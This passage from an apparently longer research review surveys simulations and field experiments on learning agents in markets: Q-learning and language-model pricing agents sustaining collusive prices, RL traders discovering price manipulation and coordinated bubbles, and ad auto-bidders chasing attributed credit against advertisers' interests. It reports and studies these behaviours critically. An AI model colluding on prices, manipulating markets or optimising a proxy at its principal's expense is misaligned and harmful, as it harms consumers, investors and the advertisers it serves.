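This is similar to the shared errors of the pricing agents in the previous section. The European Central Bank (ECB) describes a related bias, usually called the hot stove effect, in simulated fund investors that use Q-learning. Each default they experience lowers the value they assign to staying invested, so they withdraw their money too often. This makes a fund more fragile and brings the investors no joint gain, so the ECB distinguishes it from collusion. Among the speculators, the same kind of mistake happens to raise everyone's profit.

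Changing the market has different effects on the two kinds of restraint:

| | Price triggers | Discarded orders |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | More restraint | Less restraint |
| More weight on future profit | More restraint | Little effect |
| Fewer speculators | More restraint | More restraint |
| Who mainly pays for the extra profit | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |

The second row is relevant to the third of the five tests, whether behaviour changes when its consequences change. In the low-noise markets, as in the pricing simulations by Calvano and colleagues, restraint grows when future profits count for more, which is consistent with a threat sustaining it. The high-noise programs barely respond to the weight on future profits, as one would expect if no threat is involved. These comparisons support the explanation given for each kind of market, but they don't show that the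 trigger strategy would withstand a well-planned series of deviations, a test many pricing agents failed.

Both kinds of restraint make prices less accurate. In the example, an asset worth 112 trades at 106 instead of 108. The programs in the main experiments all used the same algorithm and settings, but in a March 2025 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues also let the programs choose how sophisticated their learning was. The programs often all settled on a cruder method, although any one of them could have raised its profit by switching to a better one. A firm's engineers might notice this and switch, so competition between firms could undo restraint that depends on poor learning.

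### Is this just how markets work?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion". He argues that the word means a secret agreement and connotes wrongdoing, while Dou and colleagues rule out agreement, communication and intent in their own abstract. He counts 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in 44 pages.

He has a point if "collusion" has its ordinary meaning, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that current antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent. They instead define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they jointly earn more than the Nash profit and each could gain in the short run by an action that would hurt the others. High-noise programs meet this definition because of a mistake, which Calvano and colleagues' work on pricing would not count as collusion.

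Informed traders in Kyle's model always hold back to some extent. Two speculators who bought until the price reached 112 would buy 1,200 units and earn nothing, so even as competitors they stop at 800. Only the further cut, from 800 towards 600, is unusual. In a simulation, the experimenter can measure that cut because the Nash outcome can be calculated. In a live market, an observer who sees a hedge fund trade cautiously can't tell how much of its caution is normal without knowing what the fund knew.

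### Building a bubble together

Speculators can also profit by trading more aggressively than the news justifies. In slides for the European Central Bank's Forum on Central Banking, Goldstein (2026) presented further work with Dou and Ji on programs that plan ahead. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, whose abstract Luohan Academy published, describes a market that includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs whose ability to correct mispricing is limited.

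The speculators first buy together, which raises the price. The positive-feedback investors buy in response and raise it further. The speculators then sell at the inflated price, and the price falls sharply. According to Goldstein, the programs learn to coordinate both the buying and the selling, which makes the market more volatile and fragile.

The profit comes when the speculators sell, so a program has an incentive to start the bubble only if its purchases get credit for that later sale. In this respect the behaviour is more clearly far-sighted than the discarded orders. But the programs go beyond ordinary Q-learning. They are designed to anticipate how their actions will affect later conditions, and they discover what to use that foresight for.

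### Can a lone agent find a manipulation?

A single trader may also be able to manipulate a price, depending on how the price responds to order size. Empirical studies find that a large trade usually moves the price less per share than a small one. A trader could therefore raise the price by buying in many small steps, then sell everything at once, which lowers it much less than the purchases raised it. Economists use the terms "dynamic arbitrage" and "price manipulation" for a round trip that is profitable on average purely because of the trader's own effect on prices.

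Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, built a simulated market with this property. The agent trades for 21 steps and has to start and finish with no shares. Each order has two effects:

lasting price change = 0.0001 × (order size)^0.1

extra cost per unit of trading at once = 0.0003 × order size

With an exponent of 0.1, doubling an order increases its lasting effect by only 7%. Buying 0.07 units in each of 20 steps and selling all 1.4 at the end earns about 0.0005 on average. If the lasting effect were proportional to order size, the same trades would lose about 0.0005, and with these two coefficients every other round trip would lose money too. Even with an exponent of 0.1, buying a whole unit per step loses about 0.1, because the total cost of trading at once grows with the square of the order.

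The agent did not know these formulas. It saw the time, the price and its own holdings, and trained for 500 rounds with an actor-critic method, as Frick's pricing agents did. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a statistical approach that knew the form of the equations but had to estimate their coefficients from simulated orders. Each entry in this table is an average profit in 1,000 new simulations, and for the statistical approach it is also averaged over 100 repetitions:

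| Random price movement per step | Learning agent | Model fitted to 500 orders | Model fitted to 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |

The agent made a statistically significant profit in the two calmer markets but not in the most volatile one. The highest volatility is also the most realistic, since Tsaknaki and colleagues derived it from Microsoft's share price. Even strategies calculated with full knowledge of that market made no statistically significant profit. Volatility doesn't change the average profit of a fixed series of trades, but it makes that profit harder to learn about and detect. At the highest volatility, it would take about 30,000 trials to distinguish an average profit of 0.0005 from luck.

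It is doubtful how far the agent found the manipulation on its own. It learned to buy for 20 steps, but the rules of the simulation forced the final sale. Its reward also differed from its profit, because the reward formula adds the value of each purchase, while the cash flow formula subtracts it. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent sold first. In this market, an agent profits if it trades steadily in either direction and then has to reverse everything, so the profit may be a by-product of a reward for trading one way.

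A better test would be to train the agent in a market where lasting price changes are proportional to order size. An agent that traded for profit would learn to stop trading there. Tsaknaki and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their result shows that reward-driven training can produce profitable manipulation, but not that the agent bought in order to raise the price it could sell at.

They also mention two earlier simulations. In one from 2016, the programmers supplied the manipulative actions and the agent learned when to use them. One from 2020 comes closer to unaided discovery, with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful strategies, finding a pump-and-dump scheme against trend-following traders.

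### Punishment between execution agents

Execution agents, which sell a large holding in pieces, also affect each other when they trade the same asset. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, October 2026) simulates two agents that each have to sell 100 units within ten periods. The price starts at 10, and every sale lowers it for both.

If each agent sells 10 units a period, each receives 13 less than its holding was worth at the starting price. If one agent sells 20 a period for five periods while the other keeps to 10, the faster seller loses 12 and the slower one loses 15.5. If both sell at the faster rate, each loses 16. Of these three cases, the combined loss is smallest when both sell slowly, but either agent can reduce its own loss by selling faster while the other sells slowly.

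Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of agents with proximal policy optimisation. The agents saw past prices and their own past trades but not their rival's. In all ten pairs, both agents ended with lower costs than in the Nash outcome, though higher than if both had sold at a steady pace. Memory seems to help agents keep costs low. In an earlier study by the same researchers, low costs were more frequent and lasted longer when agents could use the history of the episode.

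For the forced-deviation test, they trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the average learned schedule to find a profitable way to depart from it. They then switched off learning in the original pairs and made one agent in each pair begin with the new agent's first trade. The other agent responded by selling faster in periods two to five. In all 10,000 cases, the deviator lost more from this response than it had gained by deviating, while the responding agent's average cost barely changed.

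The 10,000 cases provide about as much evidence as 20 separate results, all of which agree. They consist of ten pairs, two choices of deviator and 500 repetitions, but random price movements were close to zero, so the repetitions were almost identical. With so little noise, an agent can also infer its rival's trades almost exactly from the price, and Dou and colleagues' work suggests that these conditions are the most favorable for punishment.

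Koulouris and Campajola also found that the responding agent could have earned more with other selling plans that hurt the deviator less. They take its choice as further evidence of punishment. But choosing a less profitable plan is evidence against a credible threat, and the agent may have learned a cruder habit of selling faster whenever the price falls more than usual. Forcing one agent to sell less than usual at the start, like the forced price rises in the pricing simulations, would help distinguish between these explanations.

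During training, early trades like the tested deviation became more common until about episode 18,000 of 40,000, and then rarer. Koulouris and Campajola see this as consistent with agents learning that such trades don't pay. But the agents also explored less and less until episode 30,000, which would make unusual trades rarer anyway. The test itself is stronger evidence, because it shows that the trained agents' reactions deter one particular deviation, whether or not training selected them for that purpose.

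### What is known about live trading

All these results come from simulations. *Deep Learning to Trade* (Sangiorgi, 2025) cites a 2020 report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, for the claim that algorithmic trading is now pervasive. Most of that trading could be done by software that follows fixed rules, so the claim is little evidence of how widely reinforcement learning is used.

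Dou and colleagues note that the SEC approved a Nasdaq order type, or set of instructions for handling a customer's order, that uses reinforcement learning. The approval puts reinforcement learning inside a real exchange, but it handles orders there rather than competing with similar algorithms as a speculator. Dou and colleagues also mention trading bots on large digital platforms and hedge funds' growing use of AI, but they don't detail how those systems learn. Aiden, the Royal Bank of Canada's execution agent, is also in commercial use.

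In their March 2025 version, Dou and colleagues report a remark by Gary Gensler, a former SEC chair, that machines in high-frequency trading already behave cooperatively without human input. Even if he was right, the behaviour could come from fixed rules or from the shared restraint of ordinary competitors. Goldstein cites the lack of suitable data as a reason for relying on simulated experiments. To repeat those experiments in a live market, an investigator would need trading records and would also need to know what each firm's program had learned about the asset before it traded and how the program was trained.

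## Whether learned collusion survives new rivals and changed markets

In the fourth of the five tests, researchers split up trained pairs and match each agent with a rival it has not trained against. An agent that has learned how to make high prices profitable should be able to do it again with the new rival. If it has only learned habits that suit its old rival, its prices should fall.

An agent that fails to keep prices high with a new rival may still have had a threat that worked on its original partner. Suppose the agents in one pair charge 1.78 and start a price war after any other price, while those in another pair do the same at 1.85. Both rules keep prices high within the original pairs, but if one agent from each pair meets the other, the price war never ends. Win-stay, lose-shift would still work with a new partner if both agents used the same two prices, because two such agents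 return to the high price from any starting point. Testing agents with new rivals therefore shows whether they have a general method for reaching high profits, but it is weaker evidence about whether they once had a threat that worked on one partner.

### Frozen agents and strangers

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning agents in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues, with 20 possible prices. They then switched learning off and paired agents from different training sessions, which differed only in their random numbers. In their original pairs, the agents had reached profit gains of 70% to 87%, depending on costs. In the new pairs, they played at the Nash level on average, and running the market for longer didn't restore collusion.

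Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with their 1,024 pairs and 15 prices. Across 2,000 random pairings, the average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, or from a price of about 1.775 to 1.534. In 7.4% of pairings, prices were below the Nash price. Two firms that both held their price at 1.534 would still have a profit gain of 22%, but firms earn less when their prices fluctuate, so the two studies roughly agree.

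Disagreement about the right price explains little of the fall. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents whose pairs had settled on the same price, the index was still only 0.138. Such agents can still differ in how they return to that price. Eschenbaum and colleagues show two pairs that settled on the same price but reacted quite differently to a price cut. They describe the agents as overfitted to their partners, meaning that each agent learned details of its partner's behaviour that don't hold for others.

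What the agents learned earlier still affects their prices. If they had chosen at random from the 15 prices, they would have charged 1.70 on average, well above 1.534. They price low in unfamiliar situations, as they did after the forced price changes described earlier.

Low prices can be sensible against an unfamiliar rival, so the price index is a poor measure of whether an agent is still pursuing profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested their frozen agents against nine scripted rivals, and the agents' price index averaged 0.155. It was highest, at 0.22, against a rival that always charged the monopoly price. But the most profitable price against that rival is 1.662, an index of only 0.42, and an agent that always charged the observed average of about 1.57 would earn 98% of the maximum profit. The same fixed price would also do well against a rival that always charges the Nash price.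 The agents may therefore have earned good profits against simple rivals without adapting to them. A better test would compare an agent's profit with the most it could have earned against each new rival.

### Agents that ignore their rivals

Eschenbaum and colleagues got high prices to persist against new rivals by letting each agent see only its own last price, which cut the number of states from 400 to 20. These agents learned high prices in only some of the markets, mainly those with higher costs. But whatever they had learned, the outcome against a new rival was almost identical to the outcome in training.

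Eschenbaum and colleagues call this robust collusion. But such agents can't punish a price cut, so they carry over a pricing habit rather than a threat to retaliate. They did worse when learning was switched back on than when it was frozen, which suggests that the high prices lasted partly because neither agent could respond to its results.

A larger experiment found a similar difference. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, trained groups of four agents for 8,000 rounds. Each agent combined a small language model with a Q-learning table, but the table set the price. In some runs each agent kept one partner throughout, and in others the agents changed partners at random, every 50 rounds on average. Agents could see their rivals' prices in half of the runs.

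Arslan and colleagues took agents that had trained with a single partner, stopped their learning, and paired them with new partners. The profit gain fell by 33 percentage points when agents could see their rivals' prices, but by only 2 points when they could not. The agents that could see prices had learned to react to them in ways that suited their old partners better than their new ones.

Part of that loss may come from meeting any unfamiliar partner. To check, Arslan and colleagues used a plain Q-learning table and paired agents with strangers from separate runs. Agents that had kept one partner lost 28 points, and agents that had trained with several lost 18. The 95% confidence interval for this 10-point difference runs from the single-partner agents losing 26 points more to their losing 7 points fewer, so it's unclear whether training with several partners makes an agent more adaptable.

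### Changed costs, prices and numbers of firms

Most of the evidence that algorithmic collusion is robust comes from agents that learned from scratch in each new market. Using such agents, Calvano and colleagues found profit gains of 56% to 71% when there were more firms or unequal costs, Eschenbaum and colleagues found high gains at eight cost levels, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found lower prices on finer price grids. These results show how widely the learning method works, but not whether an agent trained in one market would still collude in another.

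Eschenbaum and colleagues took frozen agents that had trained at one cost level and matched them with agents that had trained at another. To make the change easy, they raised product quality along with cost, so that the Nash and monopoly profits stayed the same and only the corresponding prices shifted. An agent that understood the market could have adjusted by moving its prices along the grid. But the profit gain fell by 72% on average, from about 80% to about 22%. The firm with the lower cost received most of the remaining gain, which suggests little cooperation.

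Oddly, the collapse was worst when the new rival's costs were the same or nearly the same, so a small change in the market is not enough to explain it. The change of rival was probably the main cause.

A new firm creates a different problem for agents that use a table, because a table built for two firms' prices has no entries for a third firm's. With three firms and 15 possible prices, each agent needs a table with 50,625 entries. Visiting each entry twenty times would take almost two years at one price a minute. The two established firms could keep their old tables and ignore the entrant's prices, but those prices would still affect their profits.

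### Learning again with a new rival

Firms can let their programs keep learning, which restores much of the lost profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that when Calvano and colleagues re-matched their trained agents with learning switched on, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that continued learning restored fairly high profits, even though their agents no longer explored. When the new rival had different costs, the firms' profit gains eventually reached 65% to 88%.

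Whether this matters in practice depends on how often prices change. Fifty thousand periods take almost six years if each lasts an hour, but about five weeks if each lasts a minute. A retailer that reprices every minute against the same few competitors could rebuild high prices after a change of rival, if real markets are as stable as the simulated ones.

It is less clear whether the agents' earlier training helps them recover. Calvano and colleagues noted that recovery was fast compared with the original training, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the frozen policies don't help. Recovery may be faster just because re-matched agents skip the stage in which random exploration fades, which takes up most of the original training. Comparing them with untrained agents that also don't explore would help separate the two explanations.

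Frequent changes of rival can keep prices down while agents are still learning. In the main experiment by Arslan and colleagues, keeping the same rival raised the profit gain by 27 percentage points, averaged over training (95% confidence interval 20 to 35). The effect was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. When rivals were hidden, the effect lasted, with a difference of 52 points at the end. These agents couldn't punish rivals, and most could have raised their profit at once by cutting their price. The result resembles the shared errors of the bandit algorithms, but Arslan and colleagues could confirm only part of that explanation.

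With visible rivals, the difference had shrunk to 15 points by the end and was no longer distinguishable from zero. In runs of a million rounds with a plain Q-learning table, the difference was 22 points with visible rivals and 77 with hidden ones. The agents that saw prices and kept changing partners also showed the pattern of price cut and recovery more often than any other group of plain Q-learners. They may have learned a more general reaction to undercutting, but showing this would require a test against strangers after such long training.

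Q-learning therefore does better on the fourth test than the policies it produces. Agents that keep learning often return to high profits with a new rival, while agents with frozen policies usually don't. This matches the distinction Kenton and colleagues draw between a training process and the fixed policy it produces.

### Agents built on language models

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. To use one for pricing, a firm gives it written instructions and a record of recent prices and profits, and asks for the next price. The model doesn't train in the market, so it hasn't adapted to a particular rival. It can still do well with one kind of rival and badly with another.

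Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, put such agents into the market of Calvano and colleagues. Each agent ran on the openly available model DeepSeek-R1, in a version with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A run stopped when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. They did ten runs of each kind.

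Two agents told to value future profits settled on a price of 1.80, a price index of 0.73. The average price was 1.62 when one agent was told to care only about immediate profit, and 1.58 when one couldn't see its rival's past prices. Replacing one agent with a smaller model of 14 billion parameters lowered the price only to 1.78, but the pair took more than twice as long to settle.

Keppo and colleagues also matched the language model with a Q-learning agent that had trained with another Q-learner. Prices never settled, and at the end the lower of the two prices averaged 1.51 when the Q-learner was frozen and 1.58 when it kept learning. Keppo and colleagues conclude that a mix of algorithms disrupts coordination. But the loss of the old partner could explain the result just as well, because Q-learners also lose most of their high prices when matched with Q-learners from different pairs.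 The Q-learner that kept learning had only 1,000 periods to adapt, while recovery took tens of thousands in the earlier experiment. These figures also look too low beside the others because they record the lower price, not the average.

Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers, even though the Nash price falls as sellers enter. The table corrects for this by using the Nash and monopoly prices that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers.

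| Sellers | Price reached | Nash price | Monopoly price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 (lowest seller) | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price. With five, prices didn't settle, but even the lowest was 15% above the Nash price, not 3% as the original comparison suggests. Adding sellers beyond three does seem to make coordination harder, but less so than Keppo and colleagues report.

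Sellers can also lose profit by pricing too high. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents settled at an average price of 2.31, far above the monopoly price. One patient and one short-sighted agent averaged 2.00. If both sellers charged these averages, the profit gain would be 14% for the patient pair and 96% for the mixed pair, so by this measure mixing the agents increased their joint profit.

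Arslan and colleagues tested how changing partners affects language-model agents by re-matching four of them after every round. When the agents couldn't see the rival's price, keeping one partner raised the profit gain, compared with re-matching, by 38 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and by 55 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. About half of the smaller model's effect disappeared when re-matched agents saw only their earlier rounds with the current partner, so part of the effect came from a confusing history. When the rival's price was visible, the difference for the smaller model was 22 points in one set of runs and 1 point in another. Two other models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, charged high prices whether or not their partners changed.

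### Common suppliers and shared models

Competitors may buy the same Q-learning software from one supplier, but that alone isn't enough to restore the collusion lost when programs are matched with new rivals. The programs matched with strangers in the frozen experiments already shared the same code, settings and training market. A supplier would have to do more, such as train the programs together and install them at competing firms, or limit what they observe so that they all learn simple habits. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms, even if each firm then trains its own.

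Two firms that use the same language model share more than code, because both agents bring the same trained model to the market. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, compared markets of one, two and four models. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 periods, with 20 runs of each combination. The models were the cheapest versions from four providers, with their reasoning settings at the minimum. Some of the averages were:

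| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

Markets in which all sellers used the same model earned anything from near-monopoly profits to less than the Nash profit. The GPT sellers did badly because they charged too much, not because they competed. Across all combinations, the average gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one seller of each model was clearly less profitable than the average single-model market, and after correction for the number of comparisons, that result was significant on one test (p = 0.049) but not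 on another. Lee also cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues of two-seller markets, where sellers using models from different providers colluded about as much as sellers using the same model.

Opening prices depended on the model, which helps to explain the pattern. In every run, all Gemini sellers started at 3.00 and all Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped, so a market that started higher tended to end higher. Punishment did little to protect these high prices. Once prices had settled, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. DeepSeek sellers could therefore charge about six cents less than Gemini sellers and keep the larger share of the profit.

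In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices settled at their opening level of 3.00. Each seller then earned 0.034 a period, less than half of the Nash profit. Any seller could have earned about 0.54, sixteen times as much, by cutting its price to 1.80. The sellers had instructions to maximise long-run profit, but they all kept to a price that lost them most of it.

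## Field experiments on ad bidders that buy credit for sales that would happen anyway

Almost all the evidence on learned prices and trades comes from simulations. Advertising has field evidence, because firms have used automated bidders for years and some have let researchers withhold adverts from randomly chosen customers. Comparing those customers with the ones who could see the adverts shows how many sales the adverts caused, a number that an ordinary bidder never receives.

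### How a purchase becomes credit

An auto-bidder uses tracking data to forecast conversions and bases each bid on that forecast. To provide the data, the advertiser adds a conversion pixel to a page such as the order confirmation. The pixel is a short piece of code that reports each purchase to the platform. Facebook's auction combines the advertiser's bid, the probability that the user will take the desired action and a score for the advert's quality (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022, *Close Enough?*).

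An attribution rule determines which advert gets the credit for a purchase. Last-click attribution gives all the credit to the last advert the buyer clicked, and last-touch attribution gives it to the last advert the buyer was shown. Neither rule depends on whether the person would have bought anyway, so a bidder can easily collect credit by reaching people who are about to buy. For example, someone who searches for a shop by name often already intends to visit it.

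Suppose that a sale brings in $50 of profit and that the rule credits every purchase by someone who saw the advert. The advertiser can reach two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Buy without the advert | 10% | 0.5% |
| Buy after seeing it | 10.5% | 2% |
| Attributed value per advert | $5.25 | $1.00 |
| Incremental value per advert | $0.25 | $0.75 |

If adverts cost 60 cents each, a budget of $6,000 buys 10,000 of them. Spending it on group A yields 1,050 credited sales at $5.71 each, but only 50 of them are new, so the advertiser loses $3,500. Spending it on group B yields 200 credited sales at $30 each, but 150 of them are new, so the advertiser gains $1,500. Measured by cost per credited sale, group A looks about five times as efficient as group B.

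Bidding less for everyone doesn't correct the error. If the advertiser scales down all its bids until it offers 25 cents for group A, which is what an advert there is worth, it offers less than 5 cents for group B, where an advert is worth 75 cents.

### eBay switches off its search adverts

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large field experiments at eBay. In one, eBay stopped buying adverts on searches for its own name on some search engines but kept buying them on another. Nearly everyone who would have clicked the advert clicked the unpaid link to eBay instead, and Blake and colleagues found no measurable short-term benefit from these adverts.

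eBay also switched off its adverts on other searches, such as those for types of product, in randomly chosen regions. These adverts did win over new and infrequent customers. But most of the money went on frequent customers whose purchases didn't depend on the adverts, so the average return was negative. Estimates made without an experiment had put the returns from paid search many times higher, because people who click on search adverts tend to be people who already intend to buy. In slides titled *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution*, Lewis and Wong (2018), two researchers at Netflix, put the eBay spending that had little effect on sales at more than $50 million a year.

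eBay was a household name with an unpaid link on the results page, so a little-known shop might lose far more customers by switching off its adverts. The experiments also tested the adverts and not a learning program. They show a large gap between credited and new sales, but the people who set eBay's budgets may have been responsible for much of the waste. Lewis and Wong (2022), in their paper *Incrementality Bidding & Attribution*, blame the company's use of click-based attribution to decide where the money went.

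### Randomised trials on Facebook

Facebook's Conversion Lift product lets advertisers run trials that randomly divide the target audience into a test group and a control group. In the test group, the advert appears whenever it wins the auction. In the control group, the advert still enters the auction, but if it wins, Facebook shows the runner-up's advert instead. The control group therefore sees what it would have seen without the campaign.

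Gordon and colleagues analysed 663 of these comparisons, all from campaigns that began between November 2019 and March 2020 and had at least a million people in the test group. The typical campaign lasted 30 days and covered about 7.4 million people. They then discarded the control groups and tried to estimate the adverts' effects from the test groups alone, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to.

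They used two methods, both with more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. Matching compares people who saw the advert with people who had a similar chance of seeing it but didn't. Double machine learning predicts both who would see the advert and who would convert, and uses the two predictions to correct the comparison. The table gives the median lift, which is extra conversions as a percentage of those the same people would have made without the advert.

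| Type of conversion | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The adverts in these trials produced a statistically significant increase in 1,160 of the 1,673 outcomes that advertisers measured. But a lift of 5%, which is also group A's lift in the example, means that only one in 21 purchases by people who saw the advert happened because of it. Even the better method overstated the typical late-stage lift almost fivefold.

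Some of this error would remain even if Facebook chose its audience at random, because people who spend more time online see more adverts and also buy more online. Both methods did worse on campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, where many purchases would have happened anyway. Gordon and colleagues think better statistics would not solve the problem, because Facebook doesn't keep the detailed auction records needed to work out why one person saw an advert and another didn't.

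The trials cover only advertisers that chose to experiment, and they predate the platforms' current automated campaigns. One of the three researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, though the results are unfavorable to the kind of measurement that platforms and advertisers commonly use.

### Does the bidder choose the wrong people?

The Facebook trials measure how well adverts work on average. To test whether a bidder targets the wrong people, an experimenter has to compare the advert's effect on people who attract high bids with its effect on others. Frick, Belo and Telang (2023), in *Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising*, made this comparison in a randomised experiment on 208,538 people. The campaign used retargeting, which shows adverts to people who have already visited the shop's site, and the shop left the bidding to an advertising platform.

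The platform's contract rewarded it for targeting people who were more likely to buy, and it did so. The experiment found no evidence that adverts worked better on these people. If they had, the platform and the firm would have wanted the same audience. Frick and colleagues calculate that the platform's choices reduced the firm's profit by more than any gain to others.

This is the most direct evidence that a deployed bidder follows the proxy at the advertiser's expense, but it comes from one campaign. Finding no evidence that the advert had a stronger effect on likely buyers also doesn't show that its effect on them was equal or weaker. The advertiser loses even if the advert affects everyone equally, because the bidder pays more to reach likely buyers and gets nothing for the extra money.

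### Bidding on the difference an advert makes

Xu, Shao and colleagues (2015), in *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection*, proposed changing what the bidder predicts:

standard bid = price per conversion × probability of buying after the advert

lift-based bid = scaling factor × (probability with the advert − probability without it)

The scaling factor is larger than the usual price per conversion. Without it, a lift-based bidder would rarely win an auction against bidders that count every sale.

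Estimating the difference is hard because no one can both see and not see the same advert. Xu and colleagues trained one model on all users, including those who had seen no adverts. For each auction, they used it to make predictions with and without one more advert, then subtracted one from the other to estimate the difference.

They tested the method on Yahoo's demand-side platform, a service that bids in auctions on behalf of advertisers. They randomly split users into three groups of equal size. One group saw no adverts from the campaign, the standard bidder served another and the lift-based bidder served the third. Five advertisers took part for a week each, and the two bidders spent equal budgets. Xu and colleagues counted actions, such as purchases, over three weeks. An extra action in this table is one above the number in the group without adverts:

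| Advertiser | Actions credited to each bidder | Extra actions, standard bidder | Extra actions, lift-based bidder | Rise in platform's costs with lift-based bidding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72 | 184 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 80 | 73 | 157 | 37.8% |
| 3 | 240 | 39 | 71 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 200 | 124 | 579 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 500 | 1,098 | 2,681 | 21.8% |

In total, the lift-based bidder produced 2.6 times as many extra actions as the standard bidder. An advertiser who looked only at credited actions would have seen no difference, because advertisers paid a fixed price for each one and both bidders used up their budgets. Credited actions were also a poor measure of the size of the effect. The standard bidder had six times as many credited actions as extra actions for the third advertiser, and less than half as many for the fifth.

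Xu and colleagues give no margins of error. The difference between the two bidders could easily be chance for the third advertiser and is borderline for the second, but it is large for the fourth and fifth. The researchers predicted lift from logs, a method that the later Facebook results suggest is unreliable. The test is still convincing because users were divided at random, so it measures what the bids achieved even if the model behind them was crude.

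*A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2022) reports a later trial with similar results, in which a lift-based bidder had the lowest cost per incremental action of the bidders compared. It also states that most demand-side platforms were still bidding on the probability of an attributed action.

### What it costs to learn the difference

An experiment has to withhold adverts from some people, and the lost sales are part of its cost. Adverts also tend to have small effects, so experiments need many people. If 0.4% of people buy without an advert and 0.42% buy with it, a trial needs about 1.6 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A bidder that relies on attribution has an easier task because it gets feedback from each credited sale straight away.

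Lewis and Wong describe a bidder that runs experiments while it bids. It calculates a bid for each auction, but randomly records some bids without submitting them. It can then compare people who saw the advert with people who would probably have seen it if the bid had been submitted. It uses this comparison to estimate the extra sales that each kind of advert causes, and bids no more than the profit on those sales. To limit the cost, it starts from ordinary predictions and moves towards the experimental estimates as evidence accumulates that the two differ.

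Their slides give a real example of what the change could be worth. A sporting goods retailer spent $30,500 on retargeting over two weeks. Customers in the advertised group spent $1.1 million, compared with $1.0 million in the control group. Crediting every purchase to the adverts would give $36 of revenue for each dollar spent, while the difference between the groups was about $3.30 per dollar. At a 30% profit margin, the adverts would have roughly paid for themselves.

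In an invented continuation, Lewis and Wong calculate the extra revenue separately for outdoor enthusiasts and everyone else. At the same margin, a thousand adverts are worth $6 when enthusiasts see them and $1.20 when others do. The retailer paid an average of $3.40 per thousand, so it could have made money by bidding only for the enthusiasts.

Other researchers have combined bidding and measurement more closely. *Online Causal Inference for Advertising in Real-Time Bidding Auctions* (2019) shows that the best bids reveal the adverts' effects, so a program that learns to bid well also learns those effects. *The (Marginal) Value of a Search Ad* (2026) proposes a similar learner for search adverts, where an advertiser that loses the auction may still get the sale through an unpaid result. It says existing auto-bidding algorithms often ignore this possibility. eBay wasted money on adverts for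 its own name because it could get those sales through unpaid results.

### Meta's incremental attribution

In 2025 Meta began offering advertisers a choice between standard and incremental attribution. Jon Loomer's *New Incremental Attribution Details* reports that the choice is available for some campaigns that seek sales, leads or engagement through a website. According to a description quoted in Briefly's *Meta Shares More Info on its Incremental Attribution Tracking*, models predict whether an advert caused a conversion, and the setting changes both the reports and how the adverts are delivered. The setting therefore gives advertisers something close to lift-based bidding.

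The setting doesn't require a new control group for each advertiser. AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data* reports that Meta trained the system on thousands of past campaigns and uses them to estimate the incremental conversions of a new one. The advertiser therefore doesn't lose sales by withholding adverts from a control group. But the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the new campaign resembles the old ones, and lifts in the Facebook trials varied widely, even within one industry.

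It also matters whether the past campaigns included randomised trials, because without them Meta's model would have no examples of true effects to learn from. The methods that failed in *Close Enough?* had the same problem.

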